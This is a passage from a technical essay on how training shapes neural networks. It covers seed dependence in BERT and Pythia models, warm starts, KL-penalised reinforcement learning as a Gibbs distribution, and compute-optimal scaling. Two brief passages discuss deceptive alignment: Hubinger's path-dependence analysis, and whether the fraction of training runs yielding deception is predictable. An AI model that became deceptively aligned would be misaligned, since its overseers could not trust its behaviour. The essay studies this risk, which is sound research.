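Blends of two networks from the five that did best on the word-overlap pairs kept a low loss on ordinary MNLI pairs, as did blends of two from the five that did worst, but blends of a good network with a bad one often had a much higher loss. Grouping all the networks by a stricter version of this measure produced two clusters. Networks in the larger cluster tended to use the structure of a sentence, while those in the smaller one treated it as a bag of words. A network's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS accuracy far better than the flatness of its minimum did.

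A curved path might go round a hill on the straight line between two networks, so the hill alone does not prove that a barrier separates them. Better evidence comes from Juneja and colleagues, who tracked BERT networks as they learned to recognise duplicate questions. Networks near the boundary between the clusters sometimes drifted towards the cluster that generalised well, but networks deep inside either cluster moved closer to its centre. More training of the same kind would probably not have brought networks deep inside different clusters together. In the first section's terms, these networks were in metastable states.

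The clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs, so their difference was slightly detectable on the training distribution. But the gap there was at most one percentage point, compared with tens of points on HANS.

### Warm starts

An early stage of training can also affect how well the final network generalises. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained an 18-layer residual network on half of their CIFAR-10 training images until it converged, then on all of them. This warm-started network fitted the training set as well as one trained on all the images from random weights, but it did worse on new images.

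| Network and optimiser, on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy from random weights | Accuracy from a warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Residual network, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| Residual network, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

The accuracies are low because Ash and Adams used a fixed learning rate of 0.001 and no data augmentation. The warm start made little difference to logistic regression, whose loss is convex. A few epochs on half the data were enough to make the residual network generalise worse.

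Some combinations of learning rate and batch size did close the gap, but they took about as long as training from scratch. The recovered networks' weights had little correlation with their starting weights. The first stage had left little lasting effect, as with the schedules of the normalised classifiers. Shrinking the weights towards zero and adding a little noise before the second stage also closed the gap, and kept much of the time saved by not training from scratch.

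Changing the first stage moved the outcome by 4.5 percentage points, while repeated runs from either kind of start differed by only about one point. Anyone who varied only the seed would therefore have concluded that the outcome was stable.

### Two meanings of path dependence

Evan Hubinger and Vivek Hebbar, another AI safety researcher, define path dependence as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of its training process and training dynamics. Hubinger treats high and low path dependence as separate cases in his analysis of deceptive alignment, which is also the source of one of the counting arguments in the section on small classifiers.

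If path dependence is low, one can reason about the final model from its loss and training's inductive bias, without knowing the route training took. Inductive bias is the tendency of training to find some solutions rather than others that fit equally well, for example simpler ones. One needs to know this bias to predict which solution training will reach, because low path dependence only means that repeated runs reach the same one.

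If path dependence is high, predicting the trained network requires working out the order in which it learns its features. A feature learned early can remove the pressure to learn another that would do the same job. Suppose a network can end up with feature C or D but not both, and that feature A makes C easier to learn and feature B makes D easier to learn. Whether the network learns A or B first may then determine whether it ends up with C or D, even if both give the same final loss.

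High and low path dependence each have advantages for safety. If path dependence is high, developers can learn something about the finished model from a test halfway through training, and an intervention at that point can work. But two laboratories with slightly different training recipes may get models with different goals. If path dependence is low, their models would be alike, but changes late in training could invalidate earlier test results.

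One researcher who discussed the definition expected almost no path dependence in most current architectures, because results replicate so well. Another replied that replication is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random initialisations led to the same outcome, picking out the exception would take only about 50 bits of information, since 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵, and a simple change to the training recipe can supply that much.

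His example was a two-layer network with 500 hidden units and a toy dataset. Penalising the absolute size of the weights for the first 100 steps changed the network's boundary between the classes, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. His opponent accepted the mechanism but did not want to call it path dependence, because the path makes no difference among runs of the ordinary procedure. Another suggestion was that path dependence is low for the loss and moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours.

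The two meanings correspond to two separate conditions in the first section. Agreement between seeds is evidence of concentration, while an early intervention whose effect fades is evidence of mixing. If a system mixes fully but has a broad equilibrium distribution, seeds disagree even though the starting point no longer matters. Seeds can also agree when the system has not mixed. In the binary perceptron at high temperature, students that start at random all settle into the same imperfect solution, but a student that starts beside the teacher stays beside it.

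By this standard, training from a warm start fails on mixing, but varying the random seed does not reveal this. The BERT runs fail on concentration, and the trapped networks suggest that they fail on mixing too.

### Image classifiers that follow similar paths

The strongest evidence for low path dependence comes from *The Training Process of Many Deep Networks Explores the Same Low-Dimensional Manifold* (Mao, Griniasty and colleagues, 2023), which compared image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 in 2,296 configurations. The configurations differed in architecture, size, optimiser, learning rate, batch size, weight decay, data augmentation and initial weights. Saving each network at about 70 points during training produced 151,407 models.

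To compare two models u and v, the researchers used the probabilities that each gives to every class c for every image n:

$$d(u,v)=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{c}\sqrt{p_u^n(c)\,p_v^n(c)}$$

The distance between two models is zero if they make identical predictions. For 50,000 training images and ten classes, the space of possible predictions has 450,000 dimensions, but three dimensions accounted for 76% of the structure in the distances between models, and 50 dimensions accounted for 98%. On test images, three dimensions accounted for 63% and 50 accounted for 95%.

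Networks with different architectures followed distinguishable paths through this space, and the other settings made much less difference. Larger networks followed nearly the same path as smaller ones of a similar kind but moved along it faster. Networks that had first learned random labels soon joined the path of the others. On test images, networks with the same architecture tended to make the same mistakes.

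These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that every detail of training matters. But every successful run begins close to uniform guessing and ends close to the correct labels, so the largest distances are between early and late models, and differences among finished networks are small by comparison. The gap that Ash and Adams found, about four or five test images in every hundred, could easily go unnoticed in such a map. Mao and colleagues also tested only ordinary images, and the BERT networks would also look alike if tested only on ordinary MNLI pairs.

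### The comparison with glasses

Physicists had asked earlier whether trained networks keep a memory of their history in the way that glasses do. Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing Dynamics*, likened training to a quench, the sudden cooling of a hot liquid. They measured how far the M weights move between a time t_w and a later time t_w + t:

$$\Delta(t_w,t_w+t)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\big(w_i(t_w)-w_i(t_w+t)\big)^2$$

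At equilibrium this depends only on t, the time between the two measurements. In a glass it also depends on t_w, because the material moves more slowly the longer it has been cold, an effect physicists call ageing.

Image classifiers trained on MNIST and CIFAR aged while their loss was falling. The ageing stopped when the loss approached zero, and the weights then diffused along the bottom of the loss landscape. In the standard model of a glass that Baity-Jesi and colleagues used for comparison, the energy gets stuck well above its minimum, and going lower would take a time that grows exponentially with system size. The networks did reach the bottom, so the researchers concluded that training slows down because more and more directions become flat, not because it has to cross large barriers. Only networks too small to fit their data behaved like a typical glass.

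Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024) weakened the comparison further in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*. They trained classifiers with Langevin noise on the same two datasets and found no temperature above zero at which relaxation times grow without limit. They also saw no caging, in which neighbours trap a particle for a long time. They did find ageing at low temperatures, however. The overlap between earlier and later weights also fell roughly as one over the square root of time, as a theory of glasses predicts. Zhang and colleagues' account of grokking, in the previous section, has since revived the comparison for small transformers.

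Both studies of image classifiers measured weights and losses but did not test unusual inputs. Their results give no reason to expect high barriers in a large image classifier, but a network's weights can diffuse freely along the bottom of the loss while the network still relies on a shortcut. Language models trained on a single pass through a huge corpus cannot fit it perfectly, which may make them more like the small, glassy networks, which also could not fit their data. Neither study included a language model.

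### Language models with different seeds

Pretraining a language model repeatedly is expensive, so most of the evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, an open family of models, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. All 50 runs used the same corpus, architecture and settings. The seed changed the initial weights and how documents were combined into batches.

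Among models of the same size, accuracy on standard tests was nearly the same for all seeds. The models went through the stages of training at similar times, and simple classifiers could extract similar amounts of grammatical information from their internal representations. The exceptions were two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters, in which the loss spiked and performance then collapsed. Statistics of the weights distinguished these two runs from the others, but reliably predicting final accuracy required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

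Individual answers repeated much less well than average accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement on multiple-choice questions with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where p_o is the proportion of questions on which two models agree and p_e is the proportion expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, κ peaked at about 0.7 early in training and then settled at about 0.5. With four equally popular answers, a κ of 0.5 means that two models choose the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak probably reflects a shared bad habit, since the models then had low accuracy and seemed to favour the same wrong answers.

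Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full probability distributions that five of the seeds gave for the next token. For two seeds with distributions p and q, they averaged the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_s p(s)\,\ln\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

over many contexts. Between steps 16 and 256, the models became more alike as they learned how common each token is. From step 256 to about step 2,000 they diverged sharply, although the loss of every model kept falling. This was when they began to use the context, and different seeds at first used it in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had begun.

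By the end of training, the models gave similar probabilities for common tokens and for function words such as "the". For rare tokens, their probabilities differed more than at initialisation, when all were nearly uniform. The five seeds that Fehlauer and colleagues chose include one of the two failed runs at 410 million parameters, so the predictions of normal runs of that size are probably more similar than the average across the five.

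Loss also varied little between runs in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which trained 300-million-parameter models five times with different initial weights, five times with different data orders and five times with both. The standard deviations of the loss were 0.0076, 0.0072 and 0.0082. If the variances from the two sources added, varying both would have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. Five runs are too few to draw a firm conclusion from that difference, but the result fits earlier evidence that any small disturbance is enough to produce most of the variation between runs. Averaging the predictions of several such models lowered the loss, which could not happen if they all computed the same function.

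*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) reports average accuracy over a group of benchmarks for models with 1.34 and 3.33 billion parameters. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares the accuracy of three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, using a learning score from 0 to 1.

| Quantity | Variation between seeds | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Standard deviation 0.0082 | *Pre-training under infinite compute* |
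| Average benchmark accuracy | Standard deviation 0.03 to 0.56 points | *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* |
| Grammatical learning score | Median range 0.020; range of 0.160 at the 90th percentile | *From Parallels to Divergence* |
| Answers to single questions | κ of about 0.5 | van der Wal and colleagues |

Scores on individual benchmarks can vary between runs much more than their average does. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), eight models with 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens, had very different accuracies on some benchmarks, even when the order of the data was fixed. Their scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings, were relatively stable, and so was their perplexity, which is a function of the loss.

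Some patterns in training persist when the seed changes. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) tracked which kinds of text contributed most to learning at each stage of Pythia's training. The broad sequence stayed the same whether only the initial weights or only the data order changed, though data order seemed to matter slightly more. One of the failed 410-million-parameter runs followed a different sequence.

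### Differences that appear after further training

Two models can have the same loss and nearly the same outputs and still respond differently to the next stage of training. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, showed this with 278 small transformers that differed only in their initial weights and data order. The models learned geometric facts about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two cities, without seeing their coordinates. Fine-tuning then taught the models to find the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test examples mixed the two groups.

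The pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 models exceeded 30%, and just two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. The fine-tuning seed mattered much less than the pretraining seed, except for borderline models. The researchers could not attribute good results to the initial weights or the data order alone, because neither kept its advantage when combined with others.

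Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal maps of the cities. They trained two poor models to imitate the internal activations of a very good one, which raised their accuracy after fine-tuning to 28% and 27%. Training them to imitate the good model's outputs instead left accuracy near 7%, although it brought their predictions closer to the good model's. The method also worked on Pythia models. Training a weaker seed to imitate the deep layers of a stronger one raised its accuracy on a two-step reasoning task from 25.6% to 40.3%.

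The strong version of the fast equilibrium conjecture requires two groups of networks to stay indistinguishable under any new schedule, but only on the same task. These transformers were moved to a different task, so their results do not refute it. The results do show that agreement on the pretraining data is a poor predictor of what a model will learn next. A theory of the loss would have predicted the pretraining result for all 278 models but missed the difference that affected fine-tuning.

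Speech models show a similar dependence on the first stage. In *GSLM2* (2026), an encoder learns to turn speech into discrete units, and a language model then learns to predict them. Assuming the variance from the two stages adds up, the encoder's seed accounted for about 67% to 98% of the variation in the final scores, depending on the test.

An intervention at the start of training can also have a lasting effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining. This stage improved HellaSwag scores with all three seeds. It had no detectable effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, where the change ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9, while the models without the extra stage differed among themselves by 1.6 points.

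Fine-tuning also adds variation. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same fine-tuning with new seeds produced variation about twice as large as the sampling error of the 1,000-question test (±3.4 points). In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), which covers speech recognition, the seed also changed how unequally a model treated different groups of speakers. Inequality between accents rose and fell with the overall error rate (a correlation of 0.94), but the gender gap was almost uncorrelated with it (0.004), so choosing the most accurate run would not reliably reduce the gender gap.

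### Which macroscopic variables repeat

McCoy's networks had similar overall scores on MNLI mainly because hundreds of nearly unrelated differences cancelled out in the average, which explains much of the contrast with HANS. Two of the networks disagreed on 6.9% of the 9,815 MNLI test pairs. If those disagreements were independent across pairs, the standard deviation of accuracy would be at most 0.19 percentage points, and 100 networks would cover a range of about 0.9 points. The actual range was 1.2 points.

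On the swapped sentences, the differences between networks did not average out. Average accuracy was 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points between networks. A spread that large requires a correlation of at least 0.19 between a network's results on one swapped sentence and on another. At that correlation, averaging over a thousand sentences reduces the variation no more than averaging over about five independent ones. A network that relies on word overlap gets nearly all the swapped sentences wrong together, so the score reflects a single choice of strategy.

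*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences between runs from chance differences on a finite test set. It reports on two sizes of BERT, each fine-tuned 1,000 times to recognise paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but most of this came from the test set's limited size. On an unlimited supply of similar examples, it would have been about 0.21 points. For the larger model, it would have been 2.08 points, so some of its runs really were better than others.

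The variables that stay similar across runs are therefore those that combine many loosely related decisions or that the training data determine directly. They include the loss, average accuracy on familiar kinds of examples, predictions for common words and the broad order of learning. Even these can differ when a run fails, as happened in two of the 50 Pythia runs.

When the data permit several strategies, variables that depend on which one a network learns do not reliably repeat across runs. The clearest example is whether the network relies on a shortcut. Another is the internal map that determines what it can learn next. Answers to single hard questions and predictions for rare words also vary, because there is little or nothing to average.

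Even then, the distribution over many runs can be predictable. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports that measures of cognitive bias in language models varied somewhat more between three fine-tuning seeds than general knowledge did, but that averaging over the seeds recovered a consistent pattern. For such behaviour, it could be possible to predict from the objective what proportion of runs will show it. The same is probably true of deceptive alignment, because a single learned strategy would govern many of a model's answers at once.

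## Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, whose optimum is a Gibbs distribution

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, so a single trained model defines a distribution over answers. In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, a common kind of fine-tuning, the optimal distribution is a Gibbs distribution, and we can derive it without knowing how the weights change during training. The microstates are now answers, which we can sample by giving the model the same prompt many times.

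This fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to write those with high rewards. In RL from human feedback, the reward comes from a second network that has learned to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. For reasoning models, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes, RL from human feedback also includes a penalty that keeps the model near a reference model, usually the same model before RL began.

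### Deriving the optimum

For a given prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the model gives answer y, π₀(y) the probability under the reference model, and r(y) the reward. The objective is to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which the previous section used to compare seeds, here measures how far the model has moved from the reference. The coefficient β sets the price of moving. Writing out the divergence gives

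$$J(\pi)=\sum_y \pi(y)\big[r(y)+\beta\ln\pi_0(y)-\beta\ln\pi(y)\big]$$

Now define a new distribution,

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Taking its logarithm shows that r(y) + β ln π₀(y) equals β ln π*(y) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\ln Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so π* is the only optimum.

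The formula for π* has the same form as P(f) ∝ V(f) exp(−L/T) in the first section, with the reference probability in place of the volume V, the reward in place of −L, and β in place of the temperature T. Maximising J is the same as minimising a free energy.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers. The reference model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.1, and the reward is 0 for the first and 1 for the second. At β = 1, the second answer's weight is 0.1 × e, or 0.27, against 0.9 for the first, so the optimum gives the second answer a probability of 23%. At β = 0.1, its weight is 0.1 × e¹⁰, or about 2,203, and its probability is 99.96%. The two answers are equally likely at β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.46.

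Calculating π* requires both the reward and the reference model's probabilities. Getting those probabilities requires running the trained reference model, but not inspecting its weights. The formula therefore predicts the effect of one stage of training, given the result of the earlier stages.

Solving the Gibbs formula for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z, and the term with Z cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this to train the model on people's choices with an ordinary supervised loss, without a separate reward network. PPO, an older algorithm, optimises approximately by alternating between sampling answers and adjusting the weights.

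### Fine-tuning as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read π* as a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence that the reward provides about each answer. The mathematics predates its use in language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to earlier work that treated control as inference.

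A policy is a model considered as a rule for choosing answers. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, or share it among the top answers if several tie. Korbak and colleagues point out that neither better exploration nor a reward that perfectly captured human preferences would prevent this. In their view, the penalty changes the goal from finding a single best answer to matching a distribution, which is why fine-tuned models can stay fluent and varied.

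The Bayesian reading also distinguishes fine-tuning failures caused by a bad target π* from those caused by training that fails to approximate it. A reward network's mistakes are built into the target, so perfect training would reproduce them exactly. A low temperature β magnifies these mistakes. At β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to the others by e⁵, or about 150.

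The network may also be unable to represent the target. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that π* is the best of all possible distributions for each prompt separately. A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so improving its answers to one prompt can worsen its answers to another.

### When the optimum itself lacks variety

Models often give less varied answers after RL, and researchers have usually treated this as a failure of training. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective often asks for it. For any two answers, the formula gives

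$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\ln\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a commonly used value, the better one is e¹⁰⁰ (about 3 × 10⁴³) times as likely at the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer a probability above zero if the reference model does, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents collapse. Both results are correct, but an answer with a probability of about 10⁻⁴³ will never be sampled in practice.

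When two answers earn the same reward, the last term is zero, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference model, whatever the value of β. A correct but unusual proof therefore remains less likely than a correct, familiar one, however long training continues.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a simulation with 100 possible answers. One good answer had a reward of 0.75 and a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference, and another had a reward of 1 and a log-probability of −5.95. The formula predicts that the second answer becomes more probable than the first under the trained policy when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As predicted, the first was more probable at β = 0.15 and the second at β = 0.10.

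They also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2. Either answer earned a reward of 1. In all but one of the ordinary runs, across several values of β, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. In most of these runs that number was 1, which the original model already produced more often.

I don't think the optimum explains this collapse. With equal rewards it preserves the original ratio, so a model that initially chose 1 in 70% of its valid answers should still do so after training. A run that settled on 2 would have reversed the original preference, which the formula rules out.

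The identity for J suggests a better explanation. With a 70:30 starting ratio, always answering 1 lowers the objective by only β ln(1/0.7), which is 0.0004 at β = 0.001. Always answering 2 lowers it by 0.0012. These differences are tiny compared with rewards of 0 and 1, so sampling noise can easily move a run away from the optimum. The target distribution can therefore be exact even though the objective pulls training towards it only very weakly.

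GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target by raising the rewards of good but unlikely answers just enough to make all good answers equally probable at the optimum. Many runs then produced 1 and 2 in nearly equal numbers.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to maximising the average reward. On its account, the KL penalty only opposes the pressure to collapse and needs careful tuning.

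### The distance from the optimum

How close does a trained model come to π*? In principle one can measure this, because the identity for J says that the shortfall from the best possible objective is exactly β times KL(π‖π*), as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) notes. The calculation needs Z, which is an average over the reference model's answers. For rewards of 0 and 1 it is simple. If the reference model is right with probability p, then

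$$Z=1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$$

If a model solves a problem half the time before training and 90% of the time afterwards, with β = 0.001, the best possible objective is about 0.999 and the trained model's is about 0.9. Dividing the difference by β gives a divergence from the optimum of about 100 nats. The trained model collects most of the available reward but is still far from the optimum, because it fails 10% of the time and the optimal model would fail with a probability of about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

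Several papers from 2026 derive the identity, including *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*. Published measurements of the distance for trained language models seem rare.

There is a less direct check. Of all policies at a given KL divergence from the reference, a Gibbs distribution earns the highest average reward. If the rewards of the reference model's answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the formula raises the average reward by σ²/β at a divergence of σ²/(2β²), so

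$$\text{gain in reward}=\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$$

Korbak and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Bai and colleagues in which reward grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training. They listed this as a regularity that the Bayesian view had yet to explain. A model that passed through a series of Gibbs distributions with falling temperature would produce this pattern, but so would a model that always achieved half the possible gain. Distinguishing the two would require checking whether the slope is σ√2.

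Many runs end before they converge. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), RL with a KL penalty approaches Bayesian inference only as it converges, and in practice an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping the run at a chosen KL divergence. The stopping point then limits how far the policy moves from the initial model, as β does in the formula.

### Answers that the model never samples

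An RL algorithm can only reward answers that the model has written. Suppose the one correct answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference model. At β = 0.05, the optimum gives it a probability of 99.8%. If training uses the prompt 100 times and samples eight answers each time, the correct answer has about a 0.08% chance of ever appearing. Until it appears, training doesn't directly favour it, though learning from other prompts may make it more likely.

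GRPO, a widely used algorithm, for example, draws a group of answers to each prompt and calculates an advantage for each one, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If every answer in the group is wrong, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt.

In the binary perceptron, too, the equilibrium formula favoured a solution that a search starting far away was very unlikely to find.

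### Entropy that collapses early

Exploration usually becomes harder during training because the model's answers become more alike. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the average entropy of the next-token probabilities while training 11 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems. By default, they set the KL coefficient to zero and left out prompts for which the sampled answers were all correct or all incorrect.

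| Steps completed, out of 2,400 | Share of total entropy loss | Share of total performance gain |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 73% | 76% |
| 800 | 94% | over 93% |

The last two-thirds of training therefore achieved very little. Once the model gives nearly the same answer every time, a group of samples rarely contains both right and wrong answers, so its advantages are usually zero.

The Gibbs optimum can have lower or higher entropy than the reference model, so a loss of entropy does not by itself show that training has missed the optimum. In the example with two answers, the entropy is 0.33 nats for the reference model, 0.54 at β = 1 and 0.004 at β = 0.1. It first rises as β falls because the reward goes to the less likely answer.

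Cui and colleagues derived a rule for the change at each step. If each answer has its own adjustable score, or logit, and training follows the plain policy gradient with learning rate η, then

$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln\pi(y),\;\pi(y)A(y)\big)$$

where A(y) is the advantage. Entropy falls when the answers that do well are the ones the model already favours. In their experiments this covariance was large at the beginning and stayed positive throughout, since models tend to be confident where they are right.

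They also found that accuracy R and entropy H followed a simple curve,

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

so that performance reaches a ceiling of b − a when the entropy runs out. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted a and b to the first 36 training steps and predicted accuracy over the next 200 with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. Three different RL algorithms gave the same curve. This is a successful prediction of a macroscopic variable without inspecting any weights, but it comes from the course of training and not from the equilibrium formula. Cui and colleagues caution that it may not be universal, because researchers who used other models, or answers that the model had not written itself, saw different patterns.

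*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that making the model sample more randomly only delays entropy collapse. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) traces the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. It also finds that models with a more severe collapse are worse calibrated, meaning that their confidence is a poorer guide to whether they are right. This makes it harder to interpret the trained model's probabilities as a Bayesian posterior.

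### Training without a penalty

When β is zero, as in Cui's default setting, the objective has no temperature and usually no unique optimum, because any distribution over the correct answers earns the full reward. As β approaches zero from above, however, π* approaches one of these distributions, the reference model restricted to correct answers and renormalized. If A and B are the only correct answers and the reference gives them probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, the limit gives them 0.75 and 0.25.

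Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that RL tends towards solutions near the starting model even without a KL penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use, with either GRPO or supervised fine-tuning on answers from other sources. At the same accuracy on the new task, the models trained by RL stayed closer to the starting model and lost less of their ability on unrelated tests than the fine-tuned models.

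RL differs from supervised fine-tuning in two ways that might explain this. It trains on answers the model has just written (on-policy), and it penalises wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested all four combinations of these features on the chemistry questions. Both on-policy methods stayed closer to the starting model, including the one that copied the model's own correct answers without penalising wrong ones.

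Shenfeld and colleagues also proved that, with rewards of 0 and 1, policy gradient training converges to the perfect solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. If the model can represent every distribution, this solution is the limit of π*. The training method therefore determines which perfect solution is reached, which the reward alone does not. But the theorem assumes that each step refits the model almost exactly to its own correct answers, and that the model belongs to a well-behaved family of distributions. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not.

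Small gradient steps can give a different result. According to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a policy without KL regularisation collapses to the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. This can happen because, in Cui's analysis, a plain policy gradient step raises an answer's logit by ηπ(y)A(y). If two correct answers have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1 and each has an advantage of 0.6, their logits rise by 0.18η and 0.06η, so the more probable answer gains on the other. Natural policy gradient, a variant that corrects for the shape of the space of distributions, would raise both logits by 0.6η and preserve the ratio of their probabilities. The optimiser can therefore affect which correct answers survive.

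Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to convergence on labelling MNIST digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many output distributions were perfectly accurate. They calculated the one closest to the starting model and trained a network on labels drawn from it. This network forgot less about an earlier task, recognising pictures of clothes, than the network trained by RL did. A network trained to copy the RL network's outputs forgot about as much as the RL network. RL had therefore come closer to the calculated distribution than ordinary supervised training had, but had not reached it.

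### Prompts outside the training set

Even perfect optimisation would make the policy match π* only on the training prompts, because the objective, including the penalty, is an average over that finite set. Two networks that give identical answers on those prompts have the same reward, divergence and value of J, whatever they do elsewhere. π* is also defined for new prompts, but no term in the objective trains the network to match it there. The network's behaviour on new prompts depends on how its weights generalise, which can vary between runs with the same objective, as the BERT experiments showed.

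The forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues measured is an effect of this kind, since their tests of general ability came from outside the fine-tuning data. They could predict it from the KL divergence between the starting and final models, measured only on the new task. A fitted curve explained 96% of the variance in forgetting for the small network and 71% for the language models. The Gibbs formula does not imply this relationship. Shenfeld and colleagues have no mechanism for it and do not know whether it holds for the largest models.

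## Language-model pretraining, which stops early and is still predictable in aggregate

The reference model at the start of reinforcement learning comes from pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers end this stage while the loss is still falling, so pretraining doesn't meet the convergence condition from the first section. They can still forecast the final loss of a large run from much smaller runs.

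### Why developers stop before the loss levels off

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations. A fixed budget can therefore pay for a large model that trains briefly or a small one that trains for longer. To find the best split, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with

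$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the extra loss a model of N parameters would have even after perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training for a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text.

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow in equal proportion, and that the large models of the time had been trained on too little text. One of these, Gopher, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. They used the same amount of computation to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, and it outperformed Gopher on a wide range of tests.

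Their advice has lasted better than their constants. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the results from a published figure and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Rounding caused part of the problem. The rest arose because the program that fitted the formula had itself stopped before converging. Their corrected version is

$$L=1.8172+\frac{482.01}{N^{0.3478}}+\frac{2085.43}{D^{0.3658}}$$

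For Chinchilla this gives a loss of 1.974 nats per token, of which the last term contributes 0.075. Training the same model on more text could lower the loss by at most this amount. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, it adds up to 75 nats, which changes the probability the model gives to the whole passage by a factor of more than 10³².

The next table uses the corrected formula to compare three ways of spending Chinchilla's computation.

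| Parameters | Tokens | Loss that more text could remove | Total loss |
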